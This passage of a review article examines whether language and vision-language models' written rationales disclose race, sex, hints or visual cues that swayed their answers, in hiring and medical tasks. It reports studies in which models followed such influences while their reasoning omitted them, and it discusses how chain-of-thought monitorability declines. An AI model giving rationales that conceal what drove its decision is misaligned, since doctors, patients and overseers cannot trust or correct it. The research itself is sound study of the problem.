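Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, earlier found the same kind of omission in hiring. They gave models real résumés with the names changed to signal race and gender, and told the models not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, the models treated the groups almost equally. When the researchers added details about a real employer, or said that only the top 10% of candidates should get an interview, the models favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points.

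They then examined the written reasoning. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet selected Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often, and its decision flipped for 63 résumés. Race and gender did not appear as factors in the reasoning for any of those 63. According to Karvonen's post, none of the more than 1,000 responses from three models showed any sign of the bias.

Changing names could alter more than perceived race and gender, so the researchers also neutralised the parts of the internal representation that distinguish race and gender in the models whose weights are public. The differences in decisions then fell below 2.5 points, which supports the conclusion that demographic information caused them.

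Asking a model for reasons can also change its decision. With details about Meta in the prompt, three commercial models showed racial differences of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The differences disappeared when the models reasoned first, but returned when the researchers added the top-10% rule. An audit of a model in one answer format may therefore not apply to the same model in the other.

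Karvonen and Marks suggest that screening a résumé is easy enough for a model to decide without written reasoning. The text can then justify a decision that the model would have reached anyway. On a problem that it cannot solve without intermediate steps, the model has to write down more of its actual reasoning. Many medical predictions are also yes-or-no decisions, so the same explanation would apply to them if the model can make them without written reasoning.

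Models can solve a growing range of problems without writing out their reasoning. OpenAI researchers found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. A month later, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

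### Does an omission make a rationale unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that these tests confuse an unfaithful explanation with an incomplete one. A model's answer results from a very large number of small computations, so any short text must omit most of them. A rationale could describe part of the process correctly without naming every influence.

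They first repeated the hint test on three small models. In at least 80% of the cases where the hint changed the answer, the trace didn't mention the hint. They then ran other tests on the same traces. In one, they replaced the whole trace with three dots. If the answer changed, the trace had contributed to it. In many settings, more than 20% of the traces that had failed the hint test passed this one, and in the best case 60% did.

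Zaman and Srivastava next sampled up to 128 responses per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k traces would mention the hint. For one model and the professor hint, the chance approached 90% with 16 traces. They take this as evidence that the model could mention the hint but often lacked the space to do so. More samples barely raised the chance for the small models when the hint was in code or black squares.

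Their third test separates two routes by which a hint can affect the answer. It uses the probability that the model gives the hinted answer, with the hint and the trace varied independently:

direct effect = p(hint, original trace) − p(no hint, original trace)

indirect effect = p(no hint, trace written after the hint) − p(no hint, original trace)

Suppose the probability is 0.10 with neither the hint nor its trace, 0.30 with only the hint, and 0.25 with only the trace that the model wrote after seeing the hint. The direct effect is then 0.20 and the indirect effect is 0.15. In the small models, the professor's hint had an indirect effect on every task, even through traces that never mentioned the professor. These traces therefore influenced the decision rather than just justifying it afterward.

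The sampling result is weaker than it looks. If traces ever mention the hint, sampling more of them raises the chance that at least one will. If each trace had an independent 13% chance of mentioning it, 16 traces would include at least one mention 89% of the time, but a doctor who read only one rationale would see no mention 87% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge that the language model they used to detect mentions made many errors. Their conclusions for the other tests held, however, when they kept only traces without any of the hint's words.

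The third test shows that a factor can influence a decision through the trace without the trace revealing it. The janitor's loan application may be an example. If his ethnicity led the model to write that his income looked fraudulent, and that sentence led to the rejection, the trace was part of the cause, but a reader would see only a concern about income.

The two sides disagree more about what "faithful" means than about disclosure. Zaman and Srivastava accept that the hint test measures whether a model reports a known influence, and say only that a missing mention doesn't prove the trace unfaithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a related distinction between faithfulness and monitorability. A model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because it leaves out key factors.

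Incomplete and unfaithful rationales both fail a doctor who wants to know whether race affected a recommendation. The clinical reasons in a merely incomplete rationale may still be real and worth checking, but if the model made them up to justify a decision it had already reached, checking them would reveal little about why it made the recommendation. The doctor can't tell which of these happened, or whether the model was concealing anything, just from the fact that the rationale doesn't mention race.

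## Do medical rationales mention race or sex when these sway the answer?

Only a few studies have measured both whether race or sex swayed a clinical answer and whether the rationale gave it as a reason. In the most direct one, researchers strengthened a "Black patient" feature inside two language models. This changed hundreds of answers, and none of the rationales mentioned race. Most studies of ordinary cases measure only the influence or only the wording of the rationale.

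### Changing race inside the model

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, ran this experiment on Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, two small Google models whose weights are public. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into many separate features, called latents. In each model, they found one latent that responded strongly to phrases such as "African-American" in hospital notes. They then raised that latent while the model processed a note, without changing a word of the note itself:

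new value of the latent = old value + α × (highest value of any latent for that input)

The steering factor α was 0.03 for the smaller model and 0.06 for the larger one. The autoencoder converted the altered latents back into the model's activations, which the model used to write its answer.

The prompt contained a summary of a patient's hospital stay and asked whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The model had to start with "Race:" and the patient's race, then answer yes or no and give its reasoning. The first line let the researchers check that the steering had worked. They ran the test on 500 summaries and repeated it with latents that respond to white identity.

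| Model | Latent raised | Change in share of "yes" answers | Share of outputs stating that race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Black | +0.51 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 2 2B | White | −0.01 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Black | +0.80 | 0.78 |
| Gemma 2 9B | White | +0.09 | 1.00 |

Raising the Black latent produced about 255 more "yes" answers from the smaller model and 400 more from the larger one. Ahsan and Wallace searched the reasoning for terms such as "African", "Black" and "racial" and found none in any output.

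In the published example, the smaller model at first wrote that the note did not mention race and that nothing in it suggested a risk. After steering, it gave the patient's race as African American and answered yes, giving as its reasons that the patient was under stress and taking medication for a mental health condition. A doctor could check both reasons against the note and find them accurate.

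A keyword search can miss indirect wording, such as "the patient's background", but it would need to have missed hundreds of disclosures to overturn this result. The more serious limits are in what the experiment changed and what kind of rationale it collected.

The Black latent responds to mentions of cocaine, gunshot wounds and incarceration as well as to race, so raising it may have both changed the patient's apparent race and added a suggestion of violence. Some of the extra "yes" answers could come from that suggestion. The rationales would still be unfaithful, but they would have left out the suggestion of violence as well as race, citing stress and medication instead.

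The 0.51 and 0.80 also do not estimate how much race sways these models in normal use, because Ahsan and Wallace favoured values of α that produced many "yes" answers while keeping the text fluent. They chose α using 100 other summaries.

The model also gave its reasoning after its answer, so the reasoning is a later justification, although Ahsan and Wallace call it a chain of thought. A model that reasons before answering might disclose more. The prompt asked for race on a separate line, which may have made the model less likely to repeat it in the explanation. That line doesn't count as disclosure, but it does mean race was not hidden from the reader.

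The same researchers also tested a more natural change by writing "African-American" or "white" into otherwise identical cases. The patient's race shifted the models' preference for "yes" over "no" in all five combinations of model and task. The shift was largest when the 9B model judged whether patients were at risk of uterine fibroids. This shift multiplied the odds of "yes" by about 1.7 for Black patients, which would raise a probability of 50% to 62%. The other shifts would move a 50% probability by only four or five points. However, the models had to answer with a single word in these tests, so there were no rationales to check.

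### Changing the pronouns in a question

For *MEDEQUALQA*, Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2025) wrote versions of 2,000 ordinary medical questions with "he", "she" or "they". They then made further versions that each left out one clinically important detail, which gave about 23,000 questions for each set of pronouns. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, answered every question and explained its reasoning.

The team then used a separate program to score how similar in meaning the explanations were across pronouns, where 1 is identical. The averages ranged from 0.84 to 0.86. For each comparison, the team also read 200 pairs of explanations from near the bottom 5% of scores. Of the 200 pairs that compared the original wording with the swapped gender, 167 stressed different clinical factors and 166 put the steps in a different order, with many doing both.

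Ghosh and colleagues conclude that a patient's pronouns can shift the reasoning even when the diagnosis stays the same, but their evidence is weak. They did not report how much explanations of the same question vary between runs, and this variation could account for the scores. In three of their four published examples, the final answer also changed.

Those three examples also suggest that some pairs may have differed in a clinical detail as well as a pronoun, perhaps because the comparison matched versions that were missing different details. In one example, a three-year-old has a cough and wheezing. The explanation for "she" describes the chest X-ray as "not shown" and recommends an asthma drug, while the explanation for "they" relies on specific X-ray findings and recommends a procedure to remove an inhaled object. In another, only one of the two explanations lists calcified plaques, a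 sign of asbestos exposure, among a retired shipbuilder's X-ray findings.

The team did not count how many explanations gave gender as a reason, but none of the eight in the published examples did. If a pronoun caused any of these changes, nobody could tell from one explanation alone.

In *How Can We Diagnose and Treat Bias in Large Language Models*, Benkirane, Kay and Perez-Ortiz (2024) varied patients' gender and ethnicity in difficult cases from the medical journal *JAMA*. They scored how masculine or feminine each explanation's language was, and found that these scores could differ between groups even when accuracy did not. But words such as "she" and "her" can affect the scores, and a difference in scores doesn't show whether the model gave the patient's gender as a reason for its answer.

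### A test with doctors' race and sex

*Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (2026) reports both influence and disclosure on ordinary inputs, but for the race and sex of doctors rather than patients. Language models recommended doctors from profiles that varied in rating, price, gender, ethnicity and list position. The models chose Hispanic women 5.7 percentage points more often than white men, and Black women 3.9 points more often than white men. The researchers also classified 21,143 reasons the models gave for their choices.

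| Factor | Share of total influence on the choice | Share of reasons that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 3.0% | at most 0.03% |
| Ethnicity | 3.5% | at most 0.03% |
| Position in the list | 8.2% | at most 4% |

Gender and ethnicity each appeared in about six reasons at most, while the doctor's rating appeared in 57% to 91% of reasons, depending on the model.

Short reasons would often leave out gender and ethnicity because they were not among the main factors. But if the models had mentioned gender in just 3% of their reasons, it would have appeared more than 600 times. Patients reading these recommendations would learn that ratings and price mattered, but almost never that the doctor's sex or ethnicity did too.

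### Does medical reasoning register a changed fact?

A model may fail to mention a patient's sex because it tends to leave out demographic influences, or because its reasoning has little connection with case details of any kind. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested the second possibility in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, using 14 models and four sets of multiple-choice medical questions. They changed a patient's age or sex, reversed a finding (from "reports fever" to "does not report fever", for example) or reversed its severity. They then checked whether the new detail appeared in the model's reasoning and whether the answer changed.

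They had saved the reasoning of 11 of the models, all with public weights. Across 10,615 edited questions, the results were:

| | Answer stayed the same | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| New detail appeared in the reasoning | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| New detail did not appear | 72.9% | 16.6% |

In one example, Llama 3.1 8B chose acetazolamide when asked which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. After the team changed "acute" to "chronic" in the question, the model still reasoned about acute mountain sickness and chose the same drug.

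The team's check searched for particular words, so it could have missed paraphrases. The team also had a language model judge whether the reasoning used the new information. In that check, 74.3% of cases had neither a mention nor a changed answer, so paraphrasing explains little of the result.

The 72.9% is not an error rate, because many of the models were right to keep their answers. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and never agreed that an edit had clearly changed the correct option. They agreed that the correct option had clearly stayed the same in 60% of cases and often found the rest ambiguous. The stricter clinician also judged 27% of the edited questions invalid.

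Xu and colleagues argue that sound reasoning should reflect a changed fact even when the answer stays the same. That is reasonable when the change is that a patient no longer has a fever, but much less so when it is the patient's sex. A broken wrist, for example, is usually treated the same way in men and women, so the rationale need not mention sex. The 72.9% therefore cannot show how often models conceal demographic influence.

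The cases in which the answer changed are more relevant, and in 85% of them (16.6 out of 19.5) the new detail did not appear in the reasoning. The remaining 15% overstates disclosure in one respect, because a trace that only repeats "this woman" counts as mentioning the patient's new sex. But these figures combine all three types of edit. Xu and colleagues do not give a separate figure for age and sex, and they did not test race.

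### Age and sex compared with an irrelevant sentence

Xu and colleagues report how often age and sex edits changed the answers of nine models. They also added irrelevant sentences to the questions, such as a remark that the patient drinks three cups of coffee a day. This comparison is useful because a model that changes its answer after an irrelevant addition may also change it after an age or sex edit for reasons unrelated to demographics.

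| Model | Answer changed after age or sex edit | Answer changed after irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 19% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5% | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16% | 26% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 14% | 19% |
| BioMistral 7B | 3% | 20% |
| Meditron 7B | 63% | 72% |
| Med42 8B | 20% | 26% |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | 7% | 32% |

In every model, the irrelevant sentence changed more answers than the age or sex edit. The two columns cover different mixes of questions, because the team could add a sentence to any question but could change age or sex only where the question stated it. Still, these figures give little reason to think the models were especially sensitive to demographics. Many of the answers probably changed because the models were sensitive to wording in general, and a faithful rationale would not give the patient's sex as the reason for those changes.

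Some of the remaining changes would be medically sound. Two of the three demographic edits altered age drastically and could turn a 40-year-old into a 5-year-old or an 85-year-old. Many diagnoses that are likely at 40 are unlikely at 5. Some answers should therefore change in such cases, and the rationales for those answers should include the patient's age.

### Does the written reasoning affect the answer?

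Xu and colleagues also edited the reasoning itself and let the models continue from the altered text. Deleting, cutting short or rearranging steps hardly affected accuracy, with a median change of about zero across the 14 models. When nine of the models answered without any reasoning, their accuracy differed by a median of only 0.4 percentage points. Xu and colleagues therefore call the visible reasoning "decorative", meaning it doesn't drive the answer. They distinguish this from unfaithful reasoning, which misdescribes what drove the answer.

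For some models, the written reasoning is not merely "decorative", since it evidently influenced some answers without making them more accurate overall. Cutting the reasoning short changed 30% of Mistral 7B's answers, 26% of Llama 3.1 8B's and 11% of Gemma 2 9B's. Mistral 7B's accuracy moved by less than 2 percentage points across the edits, which can happen when some answers become correct while others become wrong.

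In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested the larger commercial models ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5. They asked each model to answer 100 medical exam questions in steps, and to quote the part of the question that supported each step. Then they blanked out one quoted phrase at a time and asked again. The answer changed only 10% to 12% of the time.

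They also report that removing evidence helped more often than it harmed, and take this as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. But the two rates come from groups of very different sizes. For ChatGPT, blanking out a phrase corrected 31% of the 8 wrong answers and spoiled 5% of the 92 right ones, which is about 2.5 answers corrected and 4.6 spoiled. The quoted evidence therefore helped slightly, which fits the measured fall in accuracy from 92% to 90% after the deletions.

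Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, found a similar pattern in six models, from the medical model OpenBioLLM 8B to GPT-4o mini. Each model answered 150 exam questions and listed the clinical concepts behind its answer. Removing a listed concept from the question changed the answer only 23.3% of the time, or 19.2% when the concept was a symptom.

Low figures like these do not prove that the cited reasons were false. Suppose a patient has a fever, a stiff neck and pain in bright light. A model could rely on all three signs to diagnose meningitis and still give the same answer after any one of them is removed. Exam questions often contain several clues that point to the same diagnosis. Correct answers are likely to have more evidence behind them, which may explain why the team found that removing a concept changed 40% of wrong answers but only 21% of correct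 ones. The models' less consistent answers also changed more often after a deletion, and some of those changes would have occurred without one.

Both teams tested whether the reasons a model cites are necessary for its answer. This test can miss a demographic shortcut that the model doesn't cite. For example, suppose a model relied on a patient's chest pain, blood pressure and sex but cited only the first two. Removing either of those two might well change the answer, so the rationale could pass the test even though it omits sex.

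### Hints that the models followed but did not mention

Afolabi and colleagues came closer to that problem by adding a hint to each question, such as "the correct answer is option B". When the hint was wrong, ChatGPT changed its answer on 72% of questions, Claude on 77% and Gemini on 82%. The team searched the explanations for phrases that acknowledged the hint and found them in 51% of cases for Claude and in none for ChatGPT or Gemini.

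This is clear evidence that capable models can leave an influence out of a medical explanation even when the prompt states it. The explanations were only two to four sentences long, which left little room for anything besides clinical reasons, but they should still have mentioned an instruction that decided the answer.

Claude chose the wrong option about 80% of the time whether or not it acknowledged the hint. A reader could still have noticed the problem in half of the cases.

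The team also tested whether the position of the correct answer would influence the models. In the examples before the real question, the correct answer was always option B. When B was the wrong answer to the real question, the models chose it only 1% or 2% of the time. None of the explanations mentioned position, but this omission was not misleading because position had so little influence.

A hint is still an imperfect stand-in for a patient's race. The result shows that medical rationales can omit something that swayed the answer, but it doesn't show how often they omit demographic details.

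### When the rationale states the use of race

Models do sometimes make their use of race explicit. Young and Matthews report that in *Large Language Models Propagate Race-Based Medicine* (2023), Omiye and colleagues asked four commercial models nine questions about debunked racial beliefs, repeating each question five times. Every model repeated at least some of the false claims, and the answers varied from run to run.

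Written text is good evidence of this kind of error. If a rationale openly applies the old racial adjustment to a kidney-function estimate, a doctor who knows the adjustment is outdated can reject the advice. Because answers vary between runs, one sound answer doesn't show that the model will avoid the claim next time. The models are now at least three years old, so the study is weak evidence of how often current ones make such claims.

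The questions also raised the topic of race, which made it natural for the models to discuss it. A case history that mentions the patient's race in passing doesn't prompt a model to do so.

The same applies when a model has to choose a patient's race. In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Sorich and colleagues (2026) had two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, write 36,000 patient cases covering 18 conditions, then compared the patients' race and gender with US statistics. For example, if 60% of the generated HIV patients were Black, compared with 40% of real ones, the model would overrepresent Black patients by 20 percentage points.

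o3-mini overrepresented Black patients by a median of 44 points, and DeepSeek-R1 by 31. This was most evident in conditions stereotypically associated with Black patients, such as sarcoidosis and high blood pressure. At least one racial group's share was off by more than 20 points in 14 of the 18 conditions for o3-mini and 16 for DeepSeek-R1. Both models also exaggerated the share of whichever gender has the condition more often.

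The researchers then read a random sample of 20 of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces. When the model chose a patient's race and gender, it openly cited links between diseases and demographic groups, using phrases such as "more prevalent in", but gave no figures.

These traces do disclose demographic reasoning, which is rare in the other studies. But the sample is small and comes from one model, and the task explains much of the disclosure, because the model had to choose a race for each patient as part of its answer. In diagnosis, a model can use the race given in the input without mentioning it.

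Even the open reasoning did not reveal the size of the bias. Sarcoidosis is more common in Black Americans, and saying so would be a reasonable explanation for any one case. Only counting across many cases could show that the model wrote about Black patients far too often.

Sorich and colleagues suggest that reasoning about these links may strengthen the stereotypes, because GPT-4's median overrepresentation of Black patients was only 15 points in an earlier study. The comparison is inconclusive because the earlier study used somewhat different prompts and the models differ in much more than whether they write out their reasoning.

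Researchers can also search explanations systematically for stereotypes. Purkayastha and colleagues added race and sex to medical exam questions and developed a scheme that classifies stereotypes in the explanations by type and severity. They measure stereotyped explanations and changed answers separately, which is useful because a model can express a stereotype that has no effect on its answer. A model can also change its answer because of a patient's race and explain the change in purely clinical terms, which a search for stereotypes would miss.

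### How little evidence there is

There is little evidence on whether medical rationales disclose the influence of a patient's race or sex. Ahsan and Wallace found no disclosure, but they produced the influence by altering the models' internal activity. In Matton and colleagues' test on ordinary exam questions, demographic details had so little effect on the GPT models' answers that there was little for the explanations to disclose. *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* found an influence that almost none of the rationales disclosed, but it came from the doctor's race or sex, not the patient's. None of these studies found that a patient's race or sex swayed ordinary clinical decisions and then counted how many rationales mentioned it.

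The results point in the same direction as those from hiring and lending, where rationales almost never cited the race or sex that had changed a decision. Medical rationales are probably not much more likely to disclose such influence. But doctors have legitimate reasons to mention a person's sex or ancestry far more often than recruiters do. Models trained on medical text may mention these details more readily, either because the details affected the answer or because medical text routinely includes them.

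The chest-pain cases in Young and Matthews's emergency triage audit are a good place to check whether rationales mention sex when it changes the answer. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave only the woman a less urgent level in 91 pairs of these cases, and only the man in 10. After random flips cancel out, the patient's sex, or the first name that went with it, changed the answer in about 81 pairs. Faithful rationales would give sex as a reason in about that many. Researchers would need to collect the answers and rationales together, because DeepSeek's answers flipped far more often when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning.

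## Can a written rationale report a shortcut taken from an image?

A language model that reads "a 60-year-old Black woman" in a case history can repeat those words in its rationale. An X-ray has only patterns of grey that differ slightly between groups of patients. To disclose a shortcut based on those patterns, a model would have to link them to the patient's race or sex and cite the race or sex as a reason for its answer. An image classifier produces no text, so it can't do this. Vision-language models, which take images and text and respond in text, might be able to, but researchers have mostly tested them with other kinds of cue.

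### Explanations from a second system

If medical software shows a sentence beside a classifier's score, the sentence comes from a template or another model. Suppose a classifier gives an X-ray a score of 0.82 for fluid around the lungs, partly because the patient is a woman. A template turns the score into "findings suggest pleural effusion". A language model given only the score might add that fluid blunts the sharp angle at the base of the lung, which is true of effusions in general, but it has no information about what raised this score. If it also receives the X-ray, it can describe what it detects there, but that description isn't based on how the classifier produced its score.

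MedRAX, a chest X-ray agent, uses a language model that calls on tools such as classifiers and report generators, then writes an answer from their outputs. In *DUCX*, Xu, Jin and Li (2026) ran MedRAX with five language models. The largest gap in equalised odds was 20.8 percentage points, between patients under 60 and older patients, with a wide confidence interval of 8.9 to 33.7. Accuracy in the same test differed by only 2.1 points. The team also counted words such as "elderly" and "female" in the final answers. With Gemini 3 Flash, the count was about eight words per 100 answers higher for one age group than for the other. A word count can't show whether age influenced those answers, because the words may only repeat the case description.

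### From pixels to words

In a vision-language model, the same system reads the image and writes the rationale. LLaVA-Med, a small medical model, has a common design, and an X-ray passes through it in four steps:

1. An image encoder divides the X-ray into small squares and converts them into lists of numbers.
2. A connecting layer translates those lists into the form in which the language model represents words.
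3. The language model processes them together with the question and computes a probability for each possible next word.
4. It adds a word to its response and repeats the calculation until the response is complete.

Suppose a model is asked whether a patient's heart is enlarged, and Black patients were labeled as having an enlarged heart more often in its training data. The encoder's numbers reflect both the width of the heart and a fine texture that differs by race. The width alone would give "yes" a probability of 0.46, and the texture raises it to 0.54. The model answers yes and adds that the heart appears enlarged, in the style of the radiology reports it learned from. The texture changed the answer, but the model never represented it as a word.

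A model is unlikely to learn words for an image's demographic cues from radiology reports. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked three experienced radiologists to identify patients' race from 480 Boston chest X-rays, and the radiologists did only marginally better than chance. A linear probe on CheXzero, a model trained on Boston X-rays and their reports, identified Black patients with an AUROC of 0.78. The team then had CheXzero compare each image with sentences stating the patient's race, sex or age. This method was less accurate than the probe, though still better than chance for most groups. CheXzero therefore encoded more demographic information than it could match to a plain sentence.

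*LMOD+* (2025) reports a wider discrepancy for images of the eye. Vision-language models identified the patient's sex correctly about half the time, no better than guessing, although earlier researchers had trained classifiers to predict sex from photographs of the retina. *LMOD+* interprets this as no detectable demographic bias, but a model that can't name a patient's sex might still be swayed by signs of it. Alternatively, the encoder may have discarded those signs, in which case they could not affect the answer. Probing the encoder would help distinguish these possibilities.

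Developers could train a vision-language model to name a patient's race or sex from an X-ray, since classifiers can learn to do so. The model's written rationales might still not include race or sex among the reasons for a prediction.

### Demographic gaps in vision-language models

CheXzero is a vision-language model that writes no rationale. To detect pneumonia, it scores how well the X-ray fits "The patient has pneumonia" compared with "The patient has no pneumonia". Its developers trained it without disease labels, which in theory should reduce its exposure to doctors' labelling biases.

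Yang, Liu and colleagues tested the model on five collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. On 666 Stanford X-rays, it detected three findings with AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.94, matching or exceeding radiologists. But its rate of missed findings differed more between patient groups than the radiologists' did. The comparison by race probably rests on very few patients, because only about 5% of images in the full Stanford collection show Black patients. In the much larger Boston collection, the model more often declared sick patients healthy if they were female, Black or aged 18 to 40. This error rate differed by about 20 percentage points between women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80.

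In the Spanish collection, the gap between women and men exceeded 5 points for 31 of 48 findings. The largest gap was 24.1 points, for multiple lung nodules, with a published confidence interval of 22.5 to 26.0. That interval is implausibly narrow for 102 images. If about half of them were of women, the uncertainty should be at least 10 points either way, so many of the individual gaps could be much smaller or larger than reported.

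Further training may not close such gaps. *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models* (Mehda, Oishi and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of four chest X-ray models of the same general type as CheXzero. Every fine-tuning method improved accuracy, but the demographic gaps stayed the same or grew. Mehda and colleagues treat this as a strong hypothesis rather than a settled result because the audit covered so few models.

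The evidence is mixed for models that write full radiology reports. *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning* (2026) found no statistically significant difference in report quality by sex, age or race. However, reports on non-white women scored 0.92 on its quality measure and those on white women 1.13, so the test may have been too small to confirm a real difference. *FairLLaVA* (2026) found small gaps between groups on Boston X-rays for Google's medical model MedGemma and several others. But these models performed substantially worse overall than the best ones, so the gaps may be small because the reports were poor for every group.

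Performance gaps between groups can also depend on the prompt. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (Janizek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier finding that GPT-4o classified skin lesions about equally well on lighter and darker skin. When researchers added example cases to the prompt, it improved on darker skin and got worse on lighter skin. Janizek's team found a similar pattern in a small open model.

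These gaps don't show that the models used race or sex, for the same reasons as with classifiers. Other researchers have changed the demographic details directly, but only in the text. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 286 radiology cases, each with eight combinations of race and sex. Ten differences in accuracy were significant with a basic prompt, but none were significant when the models reasoned step by step.

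Models can even produce a diagnosis from text alone. In *Hearsay*, Vohra (2026) asked leading models about medical images without attaching them, stating only who the patient was. Claude Opus 4.7 diagnosed a 32-year-old Black woman with sarcoidosis, "suspected, based on demographics and classic pattern". The rationale cites demographics, but the prompt had supplied almost nothing else. In some other responses, models acknowledged in prose that the image was missing but still named a disease in the separate diagnosis field.

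### Which image cues do models acknowledge?

Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, compared textual and visual cues in 12 vision-language models. They asked the models which of two objects in a photo was closer to the camera and added cues that favoured one answer. The textual cues included a written hint and an asterisk beside an option. The visual cues included a hint printed on the image, a thicker box around one object, and the objects' left–right positions. When a cue changed the answer, another model classified the reasoning trace as relying on the cue, dismissing it or not mentioning it.

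Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length cited the cues much more often than the other models, which almost never did. But even the reasoning models cited visual cues less often than textual ones, and they hardly ever cited box thickness or position.

The same study includes the closest test to a demographic shortcut. The models judged whether celebrities in photographs had blond hair, which is more common among the women in that dataset. In a comparison task, they classified birds as water or land birds against matching or misleading backgrounds. The table gives the range across the 12 models.

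| | Hair colour (cue: gender) | Bird type (cue: background) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the cue fits the answer | 81–94% | 72–98% |
| Accuracy when the cue is misleading | 76–90% | 29–90% |
| Traces that cite the cue as a reason | 0–1% | 41–94% |

Many traces mentioned the person's gender, but almost none gave it as a reason. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models cite a cue, such as a lake behind a bird, when relying on it seems reasonable.

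A misleading gender cue also had less effect than a misleading background, lowering accuracy by a median of 5 percentage points compared with about 28. Most hair-colour answers would therefore have been the same without the gender cue, so a faithful trace would rarely cite it. The two sets of photos also show different people, so blond men's hair may have been harder to classify for other reasons. The near-zero rate suggests concealment, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears.

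A model may also acknowledge one cue and omit another. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 50 pictures of coloured polygons that it had classified correctly. When they added marks to the pictures that favoured a wrong colour, it chose that colour 44 times, and in 40 of those cases it didn't mention the marks. When they also added a misleading written hint, it answered wrongly 49 times, and in six of those cases it mentioned neither cue.

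By a simple count of mentions, the model had become much more open, but it was also wrong more often. Of the 49 explanations, 35 mentioned only the written hint and eight mentioned the marks in the picture. The team did not ask the model to identify the marks, so the results don't show whether the model missed them or detected them without reporting them.

Asking for fuller disclosure didn't stop the model from making errors either. In 40 of the scenes, the team prompted it to state its evidence and acknowledge any cues before answering. Unacknowledged errors fell from six to zero, but the model still gave the wrong answer 39 times. Newer commercial models varied widely in small tests. GPT-6 Luna followed misleading cues on 19 of 22 image-comparison questions and never mentioned them, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite followed them on 20 of 42 polygon questions and mentioned them every time.

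Menzat, Süss and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models*, removed a real object from each photo instead of adding an artificial cue. They measured how far this shifted the probabilities of the possible answers, and whether the explanation mentioned the object. The eight models' explanations sometimes omitted an object that had a large effect and mentioned one that had little. Explanations written after the answer matched the objects' influence better than reasoning written before it. To check that the editing itself did not cause the shifts, the team ran photos through the same editor without removing anything, and the answer probabilities shifted less.

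### Reliance on reasoning and deference to users

Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, tested whether the written reasoning of two medical models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, affects their answers. Each model answered 1,000 questions about radiology images. The researchers then changed one clinical detail in the model's own reasoning, such as whether a finding was present, and checked whether the answer changed to match.

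A model might follow the edited text because its answers depend on its reasoning, or because it defers to whatever a user supplies. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers put the same text either where the model's own reasoning would be, so that the model continued from it, or in the prompt, as evidence to trust. The table covers the questions with short fixed answers, mostly yes or no.

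| | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| Answer matched the edit when placed as the model's own reasoning | 73.5% | 61.6% |
| Answer matched the edit when supplied as evidence | 33.3% | 55.9% |
| Effect of the instruction to trust the evidence on changed answers | −1.7 points | +9.0 points |

Paraphrasing the reasoning without changing its clinical content altered at most 3.3% of answers, so random variation explains little of this. MedGemma deferred to users to some extent. It also changed its answer slightly more often when the researchers attributed the text to a senior radiologist (46.1%) than to a medical student (42.5%). LLaVA-Med showed no clear difference between the two sources, and instructing it to trust the evidence had no significant effect.

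The result is evidence that written medical reasoning affects the answer, at least in these two models. But LLaVA-Med's reasoning averaged only 11 words, and a sentence such as "the cardiac silhouette appears to be enlarged" practically states the answer. If changing that sentence changes the answer, this shows little more than that the model's answer is consistent with its written reasoning.

The test also starts from reasoning the model has already written, so it can't show why the model wrote it. A texture associated with race could have led the model to write that the heart looked enlarged, and the rationale would still pass the test.

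A model can take a shortcut from an image only if it uses the image. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested five models by replacing X-rays with those of other patients while keeping the questions the same. LLaVA-Med answered yes every time. Three of the other four changed about half of their correct answers when the new X-ray had the opposite finding, and about a quarter when it had the same one. The fifth changed its answers about equally often in both cases.

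### The missing experiment

The cues in these tests were hints, marks, boxes, backgrounds, everyday objects, clinical details and the gender of celebrities. None was a patient's race or sex that a model had to infer from a medical image. Researchers could test whether rationales report that kind of cue by combining methods they have already used separately.

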